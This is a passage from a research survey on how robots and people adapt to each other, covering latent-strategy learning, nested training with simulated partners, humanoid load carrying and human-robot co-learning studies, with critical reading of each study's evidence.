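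The study shows that practice in simulation can prepare a robot to recognise a person's pattern within 30 rounds. The researchers asked participants to choose one pattern and keep to it, so the study does not test how the robot copes when a person changes their pattern. The only participant who did better with LILI used a different pattern with each robot. With RILI, this person started at the ends of the row and moved inwards, which none of the simulated partners had done.

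The robot also needed a reward after every round, based on its distance from the block the person had chosen. That choice therefore had to be recorded, even though the robot could not see it. In a table-carrying task, the reward is easier to determine because the robot can sense whether the table moves.

### The price of learning from scratch

If carrying each table took two minutes, 15,000 rounds would take 500 hours, but Nikolaidis and colleagues' planners need only a few rounds with a new person.

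Practice in simulation saves people's time, but someone has to program the simulated partners. A designer who writes three rules for them is again assuming how people adapt, which the latent-strategy approach was meant to avoid. These assumptions do less harm here because the robot can keep learning after it meets real people. To test how quickly it recovers, Parekh and Losey asked people online how they would evade the robot and turned the answers into four new rules. RILI's performance dropped at first, then returned to nearly the best possible level over 1,000 interactions. That is faster than learning from scratch, but it is still a lot of interactions.

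### When the robot causes the rule to change

RILI allows a person's rule to change but treats the change as random, although the hallway experiment suggests that the robot can cause it. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second hidden quantity, φ, for the rule by which z changes, and lets the robot's actions affect φ as well. The paper shows that latent-strategy methods such as LILI and RILI approximate this model. Those methods leave out the long-term changes in φ and assume that the robot will soon learn the hidden quantities anyway, so it has no reason to test its partner.

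Influence seems to wear off if a robot ignores these changes. In a study by Sagheb and colleagues, 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each met an autonomous car 36 times. The car tried to make people slow down and assumed they would always react the same way. By the end, the online participants gave way less often and the drivers got further along the road. This car used a game-theoretic model rather than a latent strategy, so the result is only indirect evidence about LILI and RILI. The direct comparison with a latent-strategy method used simulated people, and the robot that planned for changes in φ influenced them more often in all three tasks.

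In another driving study with 20 people, a car that planned for changes in φ kept slowing drivers down over 30 encounters in each of two road settings. Drivers found it harder to predict than the other cars. They earned points for making progress, so they scored less when the car succeeded in slowing them.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* addresses the problem of unpredictability with a planner that has an adjustable weight for how much the robot values influence relative to transparency. In a study with people, the planner performed about as well as methods that rely on unpredictability and earned significantly more trust. To run in real time, it uses equations the designer wrote for how beliefs and strategies drift, so it does not learn the rule entirely from experience.

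### Recognising partners instead of steering them

Other recent work focuses on identifying a partner's strategy quickly. *CooT* (2025) describes a model that adapts from its record of recent episodes. When researchers suddenly replaced the model's simulated partner in a cooking game, the model took an average of 3.67 episodes to adjust, and at most six. *Dual-Agent Multiple-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a finite set of human and robot models instead of continuous adaptation. Training begins with both sides simulated, then pairs a real person with a simulated robot, and finally moves to the real robot.

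*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports the largest test with people, also in a cooking game. The researchers recorded many simulated agents playing together, learned a space of latent strategies from the recordings, and grouped the strategies into types. They trained one agent to work with every type. During a game, the agent gives each type a weight and raises the weights of those that best predict what its partner does. After each step, it redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among all types. If that share is 5% and there are two types, neither weight can fall below 0.025, so the agent can recover quickly when a partner changes strategy. A version without this redistribution failed to adjust when the researchers swapped its partner halfway through a game.

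The researchers collected data from 119 people, who each played with this agent and two others. Teams scored significantly higher with this agent than with either of the others. Unlike tag, the game is cooperative, and the agent had never trained on human data. However, each simulated partner in training kept to one type for a whole game, so the agent learned to follow a partner's changes rather than to cause them. The researchers also acknowledge that the agent can generalise only to people who behave like its training partners.

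## How can a robot be prepared for adaptive people before it meets them?

A robot that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than people can give it. One carrying robot described below trained for 2 billion steps at two decisions a second, which would have taken a human partner well over a decade of non-stop work. People also cost money, and someone holding the other end of a board could get hurt while the robot tries actions at random. Researchers therefore train such robots with simulated partners, and what a robot learns about adaptation depends on whether those partners adapt.

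### Copies, imitations and crowds

In self-play, a robot practises with a copy of itself, so its designer needs no data on people. Carroll and colleagues tested self-play in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it for a shared reward of 20. The hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

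Self-play agents performed very well when paired with copies of themselves and much worse with any other partner. In a kitchen with two pots, they learned to use only the top one. If a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually relied on everyone going round in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

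Training a population of agents together did not solve the problem. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) explains that agents with a shared reward tend to converge on the same way of playing, so the population ends up little more varied than a single agent.

To prepare agents for human partners, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used these games to train a network to predict a person's next action from the state of the game, a method called behaviour cloning. They then trained an agent with this clone, treating it as part of the environment. In a study with 60 people, clone-trained agents scored significantly higher than self-play agents (p = 0.01) and population-trained agents (p < 0.01). Compared with the best alternative, they scored higher in three kitchens and about the same in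 the other two.

Unlike a person, the clone follows a fixed policy and can't adapt to its partner. In one kitchen, the self-play agents always carried soup out by the same route, even with a person standing in it, and people learned to step aside. A clone never learns to step aside, so an agent trained with clones cannot discover that people will accommodate it. Carroll and colleagues suspect that their method had a smaller advantage with people than in simulation because people made up for some of the self-play agents' faults.

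Strouse and colleagues removed the need for human recordings. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 self-play agents separately and keeps three snapshots of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. Separate training produces different conventions, and the snapshots add different levels of skill. A new agent then learns to do as well as possible with all 96 snapshots, whose policies stay fixed.

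In a study with 114 people, this agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, population training or cloning (p < 0.001), and people preferred it. Including unskilled partners in training improved the results considerably. When paired with a model cloned from human play, the agent made 10.6 deliveries per game, while an agent that had practised only with fully trained partners made 4.7. With a partner that acted at random, they made 8.6 and 1.0 respectively.

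Later work found other gaps in the set of training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent still added onions, which made the soup worthless. All its training partners had aimed only to maximise the score, so it had never worked with one that had a preference like this. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deliberately trained its agent on different conventions. In one kitchen layout, tested with 25 people, this agent was the only one of four to beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

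Adding variety to the training partners does not make them respond to the robot. Suppose a robot trains for the carrying game with a crowd in which half the partners always choose A and half always choose B. It can learn to choose A first and then repeat its partner's last choice, which wastes at most one round with any of them. But with the copier from earlier, who begins with B, the robot would switch choices every round and never carry a table.

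### Beliefs about a partner's beliefs

To avoid this, the robot needs a model of how its partner interprets what it does. The interactive POMDP mentioned earlier, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005 in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, provides one. Its set of states is

ISₗ = S × Mₗ₋₁

S is the set of world states, l is the robot's level of reasoning, and Mₗ₋₁ is the set of possible models of a partner who reasons one level below the robot. Each model consists of the partner's beliefs and the policy that follows from them.

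These beliefs quickly become more complex, as the carrying game shows. If the level-0 robots are "always A" and "always B", a level-1 person needs only one number, the probability that they are working with "always A". A level-2 robot does not know that number, so it needs a probability distribution over its possible values. A level-3 person would need a probability distribution over those distributions.

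*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) calls this the curse of nested reasoning. Ordinary POMDPs already have a large space of beliefs and a number of possible plans that grows exponentially as the task gets longer, and nested reasoning makes both problems worse. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) approximates the beliefs by tracking a random sample of them at each level. This makes the space of beliefs easier to handle but doesn't reduce the number of plans.

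### Nested training, level by level

Biswas and colleagues replace the belief calculations with practice. Their method, NestRL, uses a version of Overcooked with three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen, so neither cook can finish alone, and the pair have 40 time steps to chop, plate and deliver one. They cannot talk. As in the carrying game, they have to settle on the same choice, and they play five episodes in a row with the same partner. Training proceeds in three steps:

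1. The level-0 partners are hand-written programs. Each makes one salad, takes the shortest path to its next job and ignores what the other cook is doing.
2. A level-1 partner learns by reinforcement learning with all three programs, without being told which one it has. To succeed, it must watch and adjust. The researchers repeat this from different random starting points to get ten level-1 partners, then freeze them.
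3. The level-2 robot learns with the ten frozen level-1 partners, again without being told which one it has.

A frozen partner can still adapt, because its network's inputs include a memory of the interaction so far. The level-2 robot has a similar memory. A recurrent network condenses everything the robot has seen and done into a short list of numbers, which replaces the nested belief.

In the carrying game, a level-1 partner trained with "always A" and "always B" would choose A first and then copy its partner. A level-2 robot trained with such partners would learn to keep choosing A, which also works with the copier. But a robot that has only met followers might keep choosing A forever with a person who never follows, and so get no reward.

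In the only relevant test, the level-2 agent worked well with fixed partners even though it had trained only with adaptive ones. Biswas and colleagues repeated the training in a foraging game, where two agents must stand next to the same fruit and pick it up at the same moment. The level-2 agent succeeded in 94% of games with fixed partners and 86% with new adaptive ones. Agents trained only with fixed partners succeeded in 93–95% of games with fixed partners and 38–58% with adaptive ones. Unlike in the carrying game, an agent in this game can see where its partner is heading before it commits.

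### What the theorem rules out

Two agents who learn together can develop private signals. For example, one might step left before fetching a tomato, which would mean nothing to a stranger. Biswas and colleagues define a signalling convention as a solution that relies on such an arbitrary signal and is incompatible with every other solution. Their theorem states that nested training never produces one at any level, given three assumptions:

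- The level-0 programs contain no private signals.
- Each learner earns the highest possible average reward with a set of at least two partners, and some single policy does as well as possible with every partner in the set.
- The partners stay frozen while the learner trains.

The proof starts with an upper bound on a learner's average reward, which is the average of the best rewards it could earn with each partner separately. Under the second assumption, some policy reaches this bound, so the learner must reach it too, which requires playing a best response to every partner. A policy built on a private signal fails, by definition, with partners who do not share the signal. The level-0 programs have no such signals, so a level-1 learner that succeeds with them cannot depend on one. The same argument applies to level 2 and beyond.

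The proof depends mostly on the second assumption, which fails in the carrying game. Over 20 rounds, the best possible reward is 200 with an "always A" partner and 120 with an "always B" partner, an average of 160. No learner can achieve both, because it has to make its first choice before it knows its partner. Choosing A first and then copying the partner earns 200 or 114, an average of 157. The assumption is closer to true in the cooking game, where an agent can watch before it commits, though watching uses up some of the 40 steps.

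The conclusion is also narrow. A robot without private signals could still misread people or settle on the worse of two sensible conventions.

### Results with artificial partners

For comparison, Biswas and colleagues trained both partners at the same time. These agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners and 18.75% with new ones. If the choice of salad were the only obstacle and each salad came up equally often, new pairs would have succeeded about a third of the time. Some pairs failed even though both agents had settled on the same salad, which suggests that they had also developed habits specific to their training partners.

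Agents from nested training lost between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points with new partners. However, the jointly trained agents apparently met agents from other joint training runs, which were equally rigid, while the nested agents met level-1 partners, which had learned to follow. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect how accommodating their partners were.

A cleaner comparison keeps the network the same and changes only the training partners. The table shows the agents' success with ten level-1 partners they had not met.

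| Network | How it represents its partner | Trained with fixed partners | Nested training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PACE** | Learns to identify each training partner | 56% | 83% |
| **Generalist** | General-purpose memory only | 53% | 87% |
| **LIAM** | Predicts what the partner sees and does | 50% | 70% |
| **LIAMX** | As LIAM, with memory across episodes | 35% | 92% |
| **LILI** | Latent strategy, as described earlier | 44% | 68% |
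| **NestRL's own** | Condensed history, no extra training goal | 63% | 82% |

Every network improved, and LIAMX went from last place to first. Biswas and colleagues report significant differences across partners for all of the six networks except PACE and LILI. In this game, the choice of training partners evidently matters more than the design of the network. Each network was tested with level-1 partners of its own kind, so comparisons along a row are more reliable than those down a column.

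In a harder version with six salads, each partner could make only two of them, and the robot had to find out which two. NestRL succeeded in 77% of episodes and the other networks in 28–41%. However, the other networks did not receive nested training in this version, so the result does not show how much of the difference came from the training and how much from the network.

GPT-6.1, a large language model, also played the game without any training on it. When every partner could make every salad, it succeeded 89% of the time, more often than NestRL's own network. When partners had different abilities, its success rate was 33%, though it rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth. An agent that can reason through the task in words may need no special preparation for a partner who will follow its lead, but GPT-6.1 was slow to notice when a partner could not follow.

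### Waiting, leading and probing

The agents developed a division of roles that nobody had programmed. Level-1 partners learned to wait, committing to a salad after their level-0 partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 robot, having practised with partners who wait, learned to go first. It committed before its partner in 79.6% of episodes, and when it did, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the robot's salad 84% of the time. Agents trained only with fixed partners went first in 23–46% of episodes, and they and their partners often got stuck. Biswas and colleagues note that van Zoelen and colleagues had seen similar waiting and initiative-taking in teams of people and robots.

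It is less clear that these roles cause success. Level-1 partners did about as well when they committed first (86.2%) as when they waited (87.9%), and the level-2 robot's success did not depend significantly on who committed first.

When partners had different abilities, the robot learned to test what its partner could do. It picked up one ingredient and held it. The partner responded after a median of 12 steps if it could use that ingredient and 29 steps if it could not. In 61% of episodes where the robot's first choice was bad, it switched to something the partner could make. Only 21% of the episodes with a switch succeeded, and none of those without one did.

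But the robot's first ingredient suited the partner in 87% of episodes, compared with a third by chance. Switching after a bad start led to success in fewer than 2% of episodes. Most of the success therefore came from choosing well at the start, presumably because the robot remembered earlier episodes with the same partner or had watched where the partner was going.

### How new were the new partners?

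The level-1 partners in the tests had learned with the same three programs, by the same algorithm and in the same kitchen as the training partners, and differed from them only in their random starting points. The researchers chose the two groups so that a partner from one rarely succeeded with a partner from the other. This is weaker evidence of variety than it appears, because two level-1 partners would also fail together if each waited for the other to begin.

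The size of NestRL's advantage also differs between versions of the work. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026), an earlier and shorter account by the same group, reports 90% success for NestRL with eight new partners and 0% for LIAM. The later version reports 82% and 50%. NestRL outperformed the networks trained with fixed partners in both versions, but the exact margin deserves little weight.

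People are a better test because they did not come out of the training procedure. Biswas and colleagues recruited 25 people online, and each played ten episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE, the strongest competing method. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). People felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it as more adaptive (4.4 versus 2.6 on a seven-point scale). PACE uses the same network as NestRL plus a part for identifying partners, so the main difference between the two was probably the partners they were trained with.

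Deliveries became more frequent over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but not with PACE (p = 0.008 for the difference). The researchers attribute this to the robot adapting to the person. The person learning to follow a robot that leads clearly could equally explain it, and the study did not measure the two effects separately. Before the main rounds, participants practised with rule-based partners and read that a partner might prefer a particular salad. This preparation resembles a level-1 agent's training and may have made participants more willing to follow the robot.

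*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needs no training population. The agent keeps a list of things its partner may or may not be able to do. After each task, it simulates how the pair would have behaved under many versions of the list and favours the versions whose simulated behaviour matches what it saw. It can reuse the list in other tasks, whereas NestRL's robot has learned to work in only one kitchen. In the table example, such an agent could consider that someone who never takes way A may be unable to, because of a bad back.

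The method needs a good model of how people act, though. In 225 recorded games of Overcooked, the 15 players often behaved quite differently from an optimal planner. The agent's estimates improved substantially when it compared people's behaviour with a range of plausible plans instead of a single best one. People could differ just as much from the partners a reinforcement learner trains with.

### Carrying real loads with a humanoid

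Two systems from 2026 apply joint training to physical carrying. Zhang and colleagues use one of them, HALO, to train a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with the learning humanoid partner described earlier.

HALO is a way of keeping this joint learning stable. At each update, it compares two directions in which the policies could change. One, u_ind, combines the change each partner would make if it treated the other as fixed for the moment. The other, u_team, is the change that most improves the pair's shared return. The "rationality gap" measures how far apart they are:

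V = ½ ‖u_ind − u_team‖²

HALO then makes the update closest to u_ind that still reduces the gap at a set rate σ. If h is the direction in which the gap grows fastest, the update is

d = u_ind − max( 0, (h · u_ind + σV) / ‖h‖² ) · h

Suppose each partner has a single parameter, the ordinary update is (3, 1), h is (1, 0) and σV is 1. The fraction is then 4 and the corrected update is (−1, 1). The first partner's update changes direction because its planned change would have widened the gap, while the second partner's update stays the same. If the ordinary update already shrinks the gap fast enough, HALO does not change it.

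Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks to zero if the functions involved are smooth and the learning rate falls suitably. Even with no gap, the pair may not find the best way of working. In the carrying game with exact calculations, the partners' own slopes, 16p − 6 and 16q − 6, together already give the direction that most improves their shared return. The gap is therefore zero from the start, so HALO would change nothing, and a pair who each choose A with probability 0.2 would still drift to B. In larger tasks, the gap arises because each partner improves its own approximate goal, and HALO corrects this.

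In simulation, HALO succeeded in 86.0% of attempts across nine carrying and pushing scenarios. The best alternative was PCGrad, a simpler way of removing conflicts between updates, which succeeded in 82.1%. The researchers then tested the real robot with a person, in five trials per task. They compared both methods with a robot whose simulated partner had been a scripted moving load with random jitter.

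| Task with a person | Scripted partner | PCGrad | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pushing an object through an opening** | 74.2 s, all succeeded | 65.2 s, all succeeded | 61.7 s, all succeeded |
| **Carrying through a narrow passage** | 101.6 s, 3 drops in 5 | 81.5 s, no drops | 76.2 s, no drops |
| **Carrying a very long board, with halts** | 5 drops in 5 | 86.9 s, 1 drop in 5 | 85.6 s, 1 drop in 5 |

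Practice with a learning partner seems to have helped, most clearly with the long board. The trials provide little evidence about whether HALO's correction adds anything, since HALO dropped the load as often as PCGrad and was only a few seconds faster.

The second system, C2C (cognition-to-control), comes from an overlapping group. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration*, fix the physical meaning of the signals that pass between the robot's parts, so a designer can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. A vision-language model proposes a path for the load, which must pass a geometric check. The learned policy adjusts the robot's walking, posture and wrists twice a second to suit its partner, and a controller turns these commands into joint torques. The policy receives its partner's position, speed and posture in the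 same format whether the partner is simulated or a person tracked by motion capture, so a person can replace the simulated humanoid.

Across the nine simulated scenarios, policies trained with a learning partner averaged 77.1–82.1%, depending on the algorithm, compared with 56.5% for the scripted partner. The learned policies appear to have been tested with their training partners, as Biswas and colleagues' jointly trained agents were when they scored 100%. The trials with a person are therefore more informative, but they are not fully independent of HALO's, since the PCGrad times are identical in the two papers. With the long board, however, the scripted robot succeeded in none of five trials for HALO and two of five for C2C, perhaps because the HALO trials included deliberate halts.

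The person in these trials changed height while carrying the load and stopped without warning for 20 seconds. The robot kept the load level and stepped in place until the person moved again. Neither paper measures whether the person learned anything about the robot from one trial to the next.

The humanoid was not learning either, because its policy was frozen. It remembers only the current moment and two earlier snapshots of the interaction, which cover about one second at two decisions a second. NestRL's robot, by comparison, can remember five episodes with a partner. The humanoid can respond to someone who stops, but it cannot remember that the same person also stopped at the last doorway.

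## What has happened when people and robots learned together?

In most of the experiments described so far, at least one partner stayed the same during measurement. The board-carrying humanoid had a frozen policy, for example, and the table-carrying robot followed a plan computed in advance. In a smaller group of studies, the robot and the person both learned during the session. These results are harder to interpret because a higher score may come from a better robot, a more skilled person, or two partners who have got used to each other.

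### Learning to tilt a tray together

In the tray game of Shafti and colleagues, the person controls one axis by tilting a small hand-held tray, and a robot arm copies the movement. A learning algorithm controls the other axis. Five times a second, it receives the ball's position and speed and each axis's angle and rotation speed, then chooses how fast to tilt. A trial ends when the ball drops into the hole or after 40 seconds. The score is 200 minus one point for each fifth of a second used.

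The robot learns by soft actor-critic. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates the return they will bring. The algorithm maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

E[ Σ ( rₜ + τ · H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are, and the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. A robot that tilts left or right with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, while one that tilts left 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33. With τ = 1, the more random policy is preferable unless its reward is lower by more than about 0.37 per step. The bonus keeps the robot exploring. The algorithm can also learn from stored experience, so it learns more from a few minutes of play.

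Seven people trained with the robot, each starting with the same agent, which had already practised for eight trials with an expert player. Each person then played 80 trials, or at most 53 minutes. After every trial the robot updated its networks, using only the last five trials. This suits a partner who is learning, because the robot soon discards data from when the person was a beginner. The pairs reached the hole more often as training went on, and their success rate had begun to level off by the end.

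### What swapping partners revealed

The researchers then froze the agents. Each person played ten trials with their own agent, ten with each of four others in random order, and ten more with their own. Three of the other agents came from people in a pilot study and one from the expert. Participants did not know that they were playing with their own agent.

Three people did consistently well with their own agents but significantly worse with one of the pilot agents, which moved too fast near the hole. Three others did better with that pilot agent than with their own. One of these three had almost no success with their own agent but matched the study's best scores with another pilot agent.

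The first three people did not stay ahead with every agent, so skill alone does not explain the scores. Agent quality alone does not explain them either, because the best agents were not the same for everyone. Some of each score therefore came from the pairing.

To compare the agents without their human partners, the researchers gave each one the same 1.27 million artificial states and recorded how it would tilt the tray. People generally did better with agents that responded like their own agent. The shared starting agent was good at getting the ball past the barrier in the middle of the tray but clumsy near the hole. The comparison showed that training mainly changed what the agent did near the hole in two strong pairs, but went wrong in two weak pairs by mainly changing what it did around the barrier, where it had already worked well.

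Joint learning can therefore produce a bad partner as well as a good one, and the pilot study suggests one reason. Ten people each trained an agent from scratch for 15 trials. Five then scored about as well with their agent as with a human expert. The other five scored worse with their agent than with the expert, and they had reached the hole at most once in the first 500 steps of training. The robot earns a positive reward only at the hole, so it has little to learn from when the pair rarely gets there.

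The swaps are good evidence that partners matter, but only seven people took part. None of them trained with an agent that had stopped learning, so much of the rise in success over the 80 trials could be people getting better at tilting. The link between similarity and success is also uncertain, because the two agents that most resembled the participants' own were also the two best-behaved.

### Practising in each other's role

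Other researchers have borrowed cross-training from human teams and had the person and the robot swap jobs. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried it with 36 people on a task in which the person places three screws and the robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others want each one drilled before they place the next.

In the normal roles, the robot counts the person's actions and uses the counts to predict their next one. It starts with an imaginary sample that represents the designer's expectations. Suppose this sample has ten rounds of the carrying game, five of them A. If the person then chooses B four times, the robot's estimate of p falls to 5/14, or about 0.36. This is below the threshold of 0.375, so the robot switches to B. If the imaginary sample had 100 rounds, 50 of them A, the person would have to choose B 34 times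 before the robot switched. When the partners swap roles, the robot adds a fixed bonus to the reward of every action the person takes in its place. It then computes a new policy from the updated predictions and rewards.

A second group kept their normal roles and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Their robot learned from the ratings using Sarsa(λ), an algorithm related to Q-learning. In both groups, the robot started with a policy that clearly differed from the person's stated preference. Each person trained with the robot in a virtual environment, then did the task with a real industrial robot.

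After cross-training, 96% of the robot's drilling actions matched what the person wanted, compared with 75% after training by ratings (p < 0.01). People who had cross-trained also trusted the robot more. To measure how smoothly the pairs worked, the researchers timed the 20 people who preferred to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one. Those who had cross-trained moved at the same time as the robot for 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 in the other group (p = 0.02), and waited for it for 7.2 seconds, compared with 10.2 (p = 0.04). That is 29% less waiting, although the paper reports 41%.

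It is less clear that the person's learning contributed. The cross-trained robot had seen someone do its job, which is far more informative than a rating, and it used a different algorithm. Either difference could explain the better match. Eight of the 36 people changed their preferred way of working during training, but the study does not show whether the robot caused this. A third group, who practised the robot's job while the robot ignored what they did, would have shown how much people gain from swapping roles alone.

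### Practising under changing conditions

Learning each other's job becomes impractical when the jobs are very different. In perturbation training, each partner keeps their own job while the conditions change. In *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* (Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah, 2017), a person and a robot put out simulated fires in five houses. Working together on one fire usually lowers its intensity by three levels, while working separately usually lowers each fire by one. Wind spreads the fires, and dryness makes houses burn down sooner. Before each move, the partners have ten seconds to suggest actions or announce their own.

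Thirty-six people each played six training rounds with one of three robots. The first group practised under changing conditions with a robot that used AdaPT, an algorithm that keeps separate Q-values for each variant of the task and draws on all of them when it meets a new variant. The second group had the same practice, but their robot used ordinary Q-learning and kept a single set of values. The third group's robot also used Q-learning, but the conditions never changed. All the pairs then took three tests.

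| AdaPT compared with | No wind or dryness | Little wind, very dry | Strong wind, slightly dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-learning, same varied practice** | Better (p = 0.004) | No significant difference | Better (p = 0.049) |
| **Q-learning, unvaried practice** | No significant difference | Better (p = 0.005) | No significant difference |

The first row gives the clearer result because people in both groups had practised under the same conditions, so the robot's algorithm probably caused the difference. The Q-learning robot did comparatively well in the very dry test, which resembled its last training session, because what it learned later had overwritten what it learned earlier. In the second row, both the algorithm and the practice differ. A fourth group, with AdaPT and unvaried practice, would have helped to separate their effects.

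The robot also learned very little from its partner. Before each training round, it practised for 200,000 simulated rounds in which it chose the best actions for both sides, assuming the person would act rationally. One real round could hardly change what it had already learned. The experiment is therefore better evidence of two partners learning the same task side by side than of them learning about each other. Twelve more people trained with AdaPT in simulation and then worked with a physical PR2 robot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that these teams also performed effectively, but all twelve people had the same training, so the results cannot show how much it helped.

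### A robot that learns how to teach

In *Mutual Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Kieson and colleagues, 2019), the robot already knows the task and learns how to encourage a person who is learning it. When the person makes a mistake, the robot chooses a response, such as a hint, a gesture or a spoken comment. This response is the person's reward, and the robot is rewarded if the person then corrects the mistake. For example, if hints have led to a correction three times out of four and gestures once out of three, the robot will mostly give hints. It will sometimes try something else, in case its early results were misleading.

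In one experiment, 34 people built patterns of blocks with a Baxter robot, and in another, 31 people learned Tetris from a computer. In each experiment, one group got no encouragement, a second got it at random, and a third got whatever encouragement the system had learned to give each person. With Baxter, the third group made significantly fewer mistakes than the other two. In Tetris, the third group differed significantly only from the group that got random encouragement.

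The random group makes this a better test than a comparison with no encouragement alone, because it separates the effect of being encouraged from the effect of a robot that adapts to the person. But with about ten people in each group, chance differences in ability could affect the results. The robot also learns about the person, but the person only has to learn the task, not how the robot works.

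### What people do while the robot explores

van Zoelen and colleagues looked at behaviour more than scores. In their simulated rescue task, a person and a robot clear rocks from an earthquake victim. The robot can lift or break large rocks but does not foresee what will fall. It divides the task into four phases and uses Q-learning to choose one of three ready-made behaviours in each: picking up everything, waiting to be shown which large rocks to move, or breaking rocks. Twenty-four people took part, and the researchers analysed 22 of them. Each person played one level five times and then a harder one three times.

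The robot's values started at 0 and all rewards were negative, so trying a behaviour once lowered its value below those of the untried ones. The robot therefore tried all three behaviours in the first three runs. This explores efficiently, but the person is improving at the same time. If they play better in the third run than in the first, the robot would attribute the improvement to the third behaviour.

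People noticed the robot exploring. Their ratings of how fluently they worked with it fell significantly in the second run, when it changed its behaviour, and rose in the fourth, when it began to use what it had learned. The ratings fell again when the harder level began.

The researchers identified 23 patterns of interaction from video and interviews. Five were stable ways of working, such as alternating between acting and waiting. The other 18 were sudden adaptations, like the jumps in van Zoelen's 2025 dissertation, and often followed a surprise.

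The researchers also sorted 21 of the participants by how they adapted. Eight did not adapt to the robot, six learned to wait for it to act, and seven learned to direct it, for example by standing over a large rock until the robot came to deal with it. With these seven, the robot chose waiting and breaking more often, even in the first level, where picking up everything usually worked best. People who had worked out how to use a behaviour made it more successful, so the robot seems to have learned to repeat the behaviour.

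This is the most direct evidence in these studies that each side's learning affected the other's, but it is tentative. The researchers did not test the difference between the groups statistically, and some people may have learned to direct the robot because it happened to be cooperative early on. Of their five expectations, the researchers considered only one fully confirmed, that different people would develop different ways of doing the task. Neither the robots nor the people clearly settled on a final strategy within eight runs.

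In a related experiment on tangible co-adaptation, 18 people worked with a robot on a leash. According to Kumar and colleagues, the robot was remotely controlled. The experiment can show how people adapt through touch and movement, but not how a learning algorithm responds to them.

### When the robot supplies the person's side

Two recent systems are described as mutually adaptive, but their main results depend on a simulated person or on the robot's estimate of the person. *Dual-Agent Multiple-Model Reinforcement Learning* describes DAMMRL, a system for people who need help reaching for things. The person decides whether to move forwards or back along one direction, and the robot corrects the others. The person also chooses whether the arm must reach each intermediate point roughly or precisely before it continues. The robot chooses a small or large step along each of three axes. The two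 levels of precision and eight combinations of step sizes give 16 options, and a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, learns which ones work well.

The comparison of control methods took place entirely in simulation. The simulated person made mistakes 20% of the time when moving roughly and 10% when moving precisely. The designers held these rates constant, so the person's skill did not improve. The robot took smaller steps near the target when the reward counted only accuracy, and larger steps when it also counted time.

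Healthy volunteers then used a pressure sensor to guide a simulated arm, which reached its target steadily. The paper does not say how many took part or measure whether they learned. It also says that the system has not yet been tested with a physical robot, although its conclusion refers to physical hardware. DAMMRL is therefore a plan for mutual adaptation, with little evidence so far about people.

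In *SIL* (symbiotic interactive learning), Nwankwo, Ellensohn and colleagues (2025) study robots that take spoken or written instructions. If someone says "go there and return", the robot asks what they mean, suggests places from earlier conversations and remembers the answer. A language model interprets the words, and a smaller network learns from triplets of past instructions. Training moves the network's representation of the latest instruction closer to that of a similar one that succeeded and further from that of one that failed or meant something else. The network thus learns which instructions belong together. SIL does not use reinforcement learning, which would instead learn which actions earn the most reward.

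Over 350 episodes, the full SIL system completed 90.4% of its tasks. Without the co-adaptation mechanism, it completed 61.7%. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, completed 60.1% without memory or the ability to adapt. The differences are large, but some tasks required the robot to recall an earlier journey or a nickname it had learned, which a system without memory can hardly do.

The researchers also report strong agreement between the person's beliefs and the robot's. The measure is

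alignment = ½ (1 + cos θ) · kᴴ · kᴿ

where θ is the angle between two lists of numbers, one for each partner's understanding of the task, and kᴴ and kᴿ are confidence levels between 0 and 1. Complete agreement with both confidences at 0.9 gives 0.81. SIL averaged 0.83, but the robot computes both lists itself, and its update rule lets each list influence the other. The score shows that the robot's picture of the person agrees with its picture of the task. It does not show whether the person changed, or even whether the robot understood them correctly.

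### Whose learning was it?

Researchers can't stop a person from learning, but they can freeze the robot's policy, swap partners or keep giving the person a new partner. To see what a swap measures, suppose one pair in the carrying game has settled on A and another on B. The researchers freeze both robots' policies and test each person with each robot for one round.

| | Robot from pair 1 | Robot from pair 2 |
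|---|---|---|
| **Person from pair 1** | 10 | 0 |
| **Person from pair 2** | 0 | 6 |

The four scores average 4. Person 1 and robot 1 each average 5, which is 1 above that. If skill simply added up, the two would score 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 together. They score 10, and the extra 4 points come from the pairing. Statisticians call this an interaction effect.

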